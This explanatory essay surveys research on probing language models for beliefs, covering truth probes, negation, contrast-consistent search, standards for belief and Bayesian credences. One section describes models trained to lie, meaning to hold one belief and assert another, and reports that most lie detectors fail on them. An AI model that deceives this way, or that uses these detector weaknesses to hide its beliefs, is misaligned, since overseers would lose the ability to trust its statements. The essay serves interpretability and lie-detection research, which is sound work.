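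Swapping the names could help decide between these interpretations. "France is in Paris" is false, but its words are as closely associated as those of "Paris is in France". If the early probe classified both as true, association would be the better explanation.

Other researchers have looked for a part that stands for "not". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) took a direction for negation from English sentences and used it to edit three language models as they processed Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Adding the direction added a negation at least 85.6% of the time, and the reverse edit removed one at least 88% of the time. Propositional structure requires a part like this, which recurs across many sentences and languages. But these success rates measure only whether a negation is present, not how it affects truth. A next step would be to add the direction to "Paris is in France"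 in an early layer and check whether the output of the truth probe in a middle layer changes from true to false.

### When p and not-p add up to 1.6

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) had already used negation to criticise two well-known ways of probing for belief. One, from Azaria and Mitchell, trains a small nonlinear network on true and false statements about topics such as animals, companies and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters and tested them on three late layers. The table shows the range of accuracy across those layers.

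| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negations, trained on affirmatives only | Negations, trained on some negations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the affirmative version of every test statement and hundreds of negations from the other topic, but the probes still did little better than guessing. The change from early to middle layers that Poulis and colleagues describe doesn't explain this, since the probed layers were among the model's last. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tests this on models of varying capability. That is plausible, but the paper counts a probe as successful if its AUC is above 0.5, which is a very low bar for a detector of belief.

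The other method, contrast-consistent search, comes from Burns and colleagues and uses no labels. It relies on the requirement that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "The earth orbits the sun" and 0.7 to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", a total of 1.6. A person with those degrees of belief would think it fair to pay 90p for a ticket worth £1 if the earth orbits the sun, and 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so a person who buys both is certain to lose 60p.

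Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to avoid such totals. For each pair of statements it adds two penalties:

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + (the smaller of p₁ and p₂)²

The first term penalises totals other than 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. For 0.9 and 0.7, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.49, which add up to 0.85. A probe that gave 0.97 and 0.04 would have a total penalty of 0.0017.

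The probe can easily get such a low penalty without detecting truth, by giving a score close to 1 to every sentence without "not" and close to 0 to every sentence with it. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost exactly this pattern in one layer, where the averages were 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negations, although only about half of each were true. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Burns and colleagues had a procedure for hiding the difference between the two kinds of sentence from the probe, but it didn't work on these data.

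Better data might prevent this shortcut, but many properties besides truth would still satisfy the rule. For example, the probability that a statement is true *and commonly believed* and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. A probe could therefore be perfectly coherent and still measure something other than truth.

A total of 1.6 doesn't prove that the model is incoherent, either. The researchers trained the probe, not the model, to produce those numbers. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts use only the uncle's information, but they are not his beliefs. Contrast-consistent search is especially unsuitable for measuring degrees of belief, because its training loss is always lower for outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 than for 0.6 and 0.4,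 however unsure the model is.

### Four standards for belief

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief. They treat all four as matters of degree and argue that none is enough alone.

*Accuracy* requires the decoded states to be mostly right about things the model is in a position to know. As with the principle of charity in interpretivism, one starts with obvious cases rather than harder questions like monetary policy. Truth probes do well, but only on simple, settled facts, because researchers can't label a claim like "humans have free will" as true or false. This means they can't check the probe on the questions where they would most like to know what a model believes.

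*Coherence* requires the decoded states to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work for "and", "or" and "not". The probes of Poulis and colleagues partly meet this standard. In the middle layers, a probe trained on single facts about cities also worked on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". However, AUC measures only how a probe ranks statements of the same kind. A probe that scored true affirmatives at 0.9, false affirmatives at 0.2, true negations at 0.95 and false negations at 0.7 would have a perfect AUC of 1 on both sets, but its scores for a true statement and its negation would add up to 1.6 instead of 1.

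*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, and the evidence is mixed. The transfer from numbers to Spanish supports it. But Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on single facts did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Training on harder examples didn't fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

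Wording also mattered. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the statements about cities, the truth direction became nearly perpendicular to the original one in some layers. But with such instructions, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to facts about cities. Perhaps a model evaluates a statement differently when it has to judge it than when it only reads it. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some of the probes' failures may come from sums the models got wrong.

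Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for convenience. A model might track truth piecemeal, and it would then have beliefs in some sense but no single state that researchers could look up. They also expect that a better theory of where to probe could make a model seem more uniform. For instance, a model might evaluate A and B separately before it evaluates "A and B", so the right place to probe would depend on the complexity of the sentence.

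*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as it would rely on a belief. The edits by Marks and Tegmark made models call false translations true, which is some evidence of use, but they measured only the verdict on the edited statement. A person who stopped believing that "carne" means "meat" would also translate menus differently. Herrmann and Levinstein give a hypothetical example of a broader test, in which a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers move the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, the state has affected a decision as well as a verdict. Herrmann and Levinstein say that there are no comprehensive tests for use yet.

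The best truth probes are accurate about simple facts and respond correctly to "not" in some layers. Edits show that models use something close to what these probes find. The evidence for uniformity is much weaker, and few of these studies test whether an edited "belief" affects the model's other conclusions.

### Truth and its rivals

Even a state that met all four standards fairly well might track something that usually accompanies truth. The easiest alternative to test is likelihood, since true sentences are often likely ones. The correlation between truth and the probability that the 70B Llama-2 model gave the text was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse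 than guessing on some sets where true statements were not generally the likely ones. Truth probes that succeed on negations must therefore be detecting more than likelihood.

The possibility that a probe tracks common opinion is much harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark say that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate what is true from what people commonly believe, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) acknowledges the same difficulty. One could test a probe on popular misconceptions that a model has good evidence against, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. If the probe classified the claim as true, it might be tracking common opinion, or the model might share the misconception. To tell which, researchers would need independent evidence of what the model believes.

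Another possibility is that a truth direction encodes whether a text is reliable, rather than whether a particular sentence is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appeared alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. It first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. This is a good explanation of how sensitivity to truth could arise from predicting text. But in such a setting, the model only needs to represent whether the text is reliable, and a generally reliable text could still contain a false sentence.

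For lie detection, the most important rival to the view that a probe tracks what a model believes is that it tracks what the model is going to *assert*. To separate the two, researchers need models that believe one thing and say another. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 such models and checked their hidden beliefs by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. It tested two probes, a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that read the written reasoning, both on these models and on 31 ordinary models prompted to lie. With prompted lies, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, only the judge still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the other three did much worse.

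The judge had an advantage, because Cooney had used the same kind of written reasoning to decide which models had hidden beliefs. The drop in the probes' scores is the more important result. A prompt that encourages lying may leave traces in the activations, such as a role-playing state, and a probe could detect these without detecting any conflict between what the model believes and what it says. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

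### Degrees of belief that change with the evidence

The four standards concern what a model believes at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs should change, although one would expect a belief to respond to evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, looked for degrees of belief that change as they should.

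Their models recommend flights to a user over five rounds. In each round the model sees three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then learns which one the user prefers. An ideal assistant would update its beliefs about what the user cares about by Bayes' rule:

new probability ∝ old probability × probability of the user's choice, given that preference

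Suppose an assistant assigns a probability of 0.5 to a user caring most about price and 0.5 to the user caring most about duration. The user then picks a short, expensive flight. If someone who cares most about duration would pick it with probability 0.9, and someone who cares most about price with probability 0.3, multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.15. Dividing 0.45 by the sum, 0.6, gives a new probability of 0.75 that the user cares most about duration.

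The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B. Earlier researchers had trained one on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its reasonable mistakes, and the other on the flights that users actually preferred. The new study used linear probes to try to recover the ideal assistant's probabilities before and after the last update (the prior and the posterior), and the size of that update, from each model's activations.

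| | Trained on ideal recommendations | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Distance of decoded prior from ideal (0 is a perfect match) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Distance of decoded posterior from ideal | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of decoded and ideal updates | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy after researchers inject a new belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
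| Agreement if a program chooses using the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For the injections, the researchers averaged the activations from the 500 cases in which the ideal assistant was most confident of, say, a preference for cheap flights. They mixed this average into the model's own activations and checked whether its recommendation changed when, and only when, the new belief implied it should. The model trained on ideal recommendations usually passed this test, while the other model did little better than chance. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

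The last row of the table suggests that the model trained on users' choices went wrong by not fully using the information it carried about the user. A simple program that calculated the best flight from the beliefs decoded from the model did better than the model itself (0.78 against 0.69). The decoded probabilities are fairly close to the ideal ones, but by the standard of use, the case for calling them the model's beliefs is weak. Even in the other model, the prior could still be decoded in the top layers, where injections no longer worked.

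This is some of the best evidence that a probe can decode something like a credence, or degree of belief, because the decoded probabilities respond to evidence and affect a choice. But the injections had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers, since edits at a single position and layer did nothing. How closely a decoded belief matched the ideal one in a given case didn't predict how closely the model's choices matched the ideal ones. And the models had special training on one narrow task, so the result shows that a language model can have such states, not that an ordinary chatbot has them about everything it discusses.

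### Believed, supposed or wanted

In the flight models, a state for *the user wants a cheap flight* is at most a belief about a desire, not a desire of the model's own. The same goes for probes that decode what a character in a story believes. *Truth-value judgment in language models* mentions work that used linear probes to decode beliefs from two different perspectives, which suggests that a model can keep a character's view of the facts separate from another view. In such cases the attitude is part of the content, so decoding it doesn't show which attitude the model itself takes.

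There is much less evidence about models' attitudes other than belief and knowledge. Chalmers noted in 2025 that research of this kind had paid them little attention. *Truth-value judgment in language models* provides the nearest evidence about supposition. It found that truth directions depend on context, so putting a premise before a statement can change how the probe classifies the statement. The model may have accepted the premise and revised its beliefs, or it may only be working out what would be true if the premise were. A person can suppose that Paris is in Italy, reason from that, and drop the idea a minute later. One way to distinguish the two would be to cancel the premise later in the text and check whether the model still relies on it when giving travel advice.

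A direct test would hold the content fixed and vary the attitude. An AI agent planning a delivery could read that the bridge is closed, be asked to suppose that it is closed, or be given the goal of closing it. A probe for *the bridge is closed* should detect that content in all three cases, and a second probe, trained on other contents, should distinguish the three attitudes. Because words like "suppose" reveal the attitude, the second probe would have to outperform a baseline that uses only the wording. Researchers could then edit the attitude without changing the content and check how the agent's plan changes. An agent that believes the bridge is closed should take another route, one that only supposes it should plan for both possibilities, and one that wants it closed should look for a barrier.
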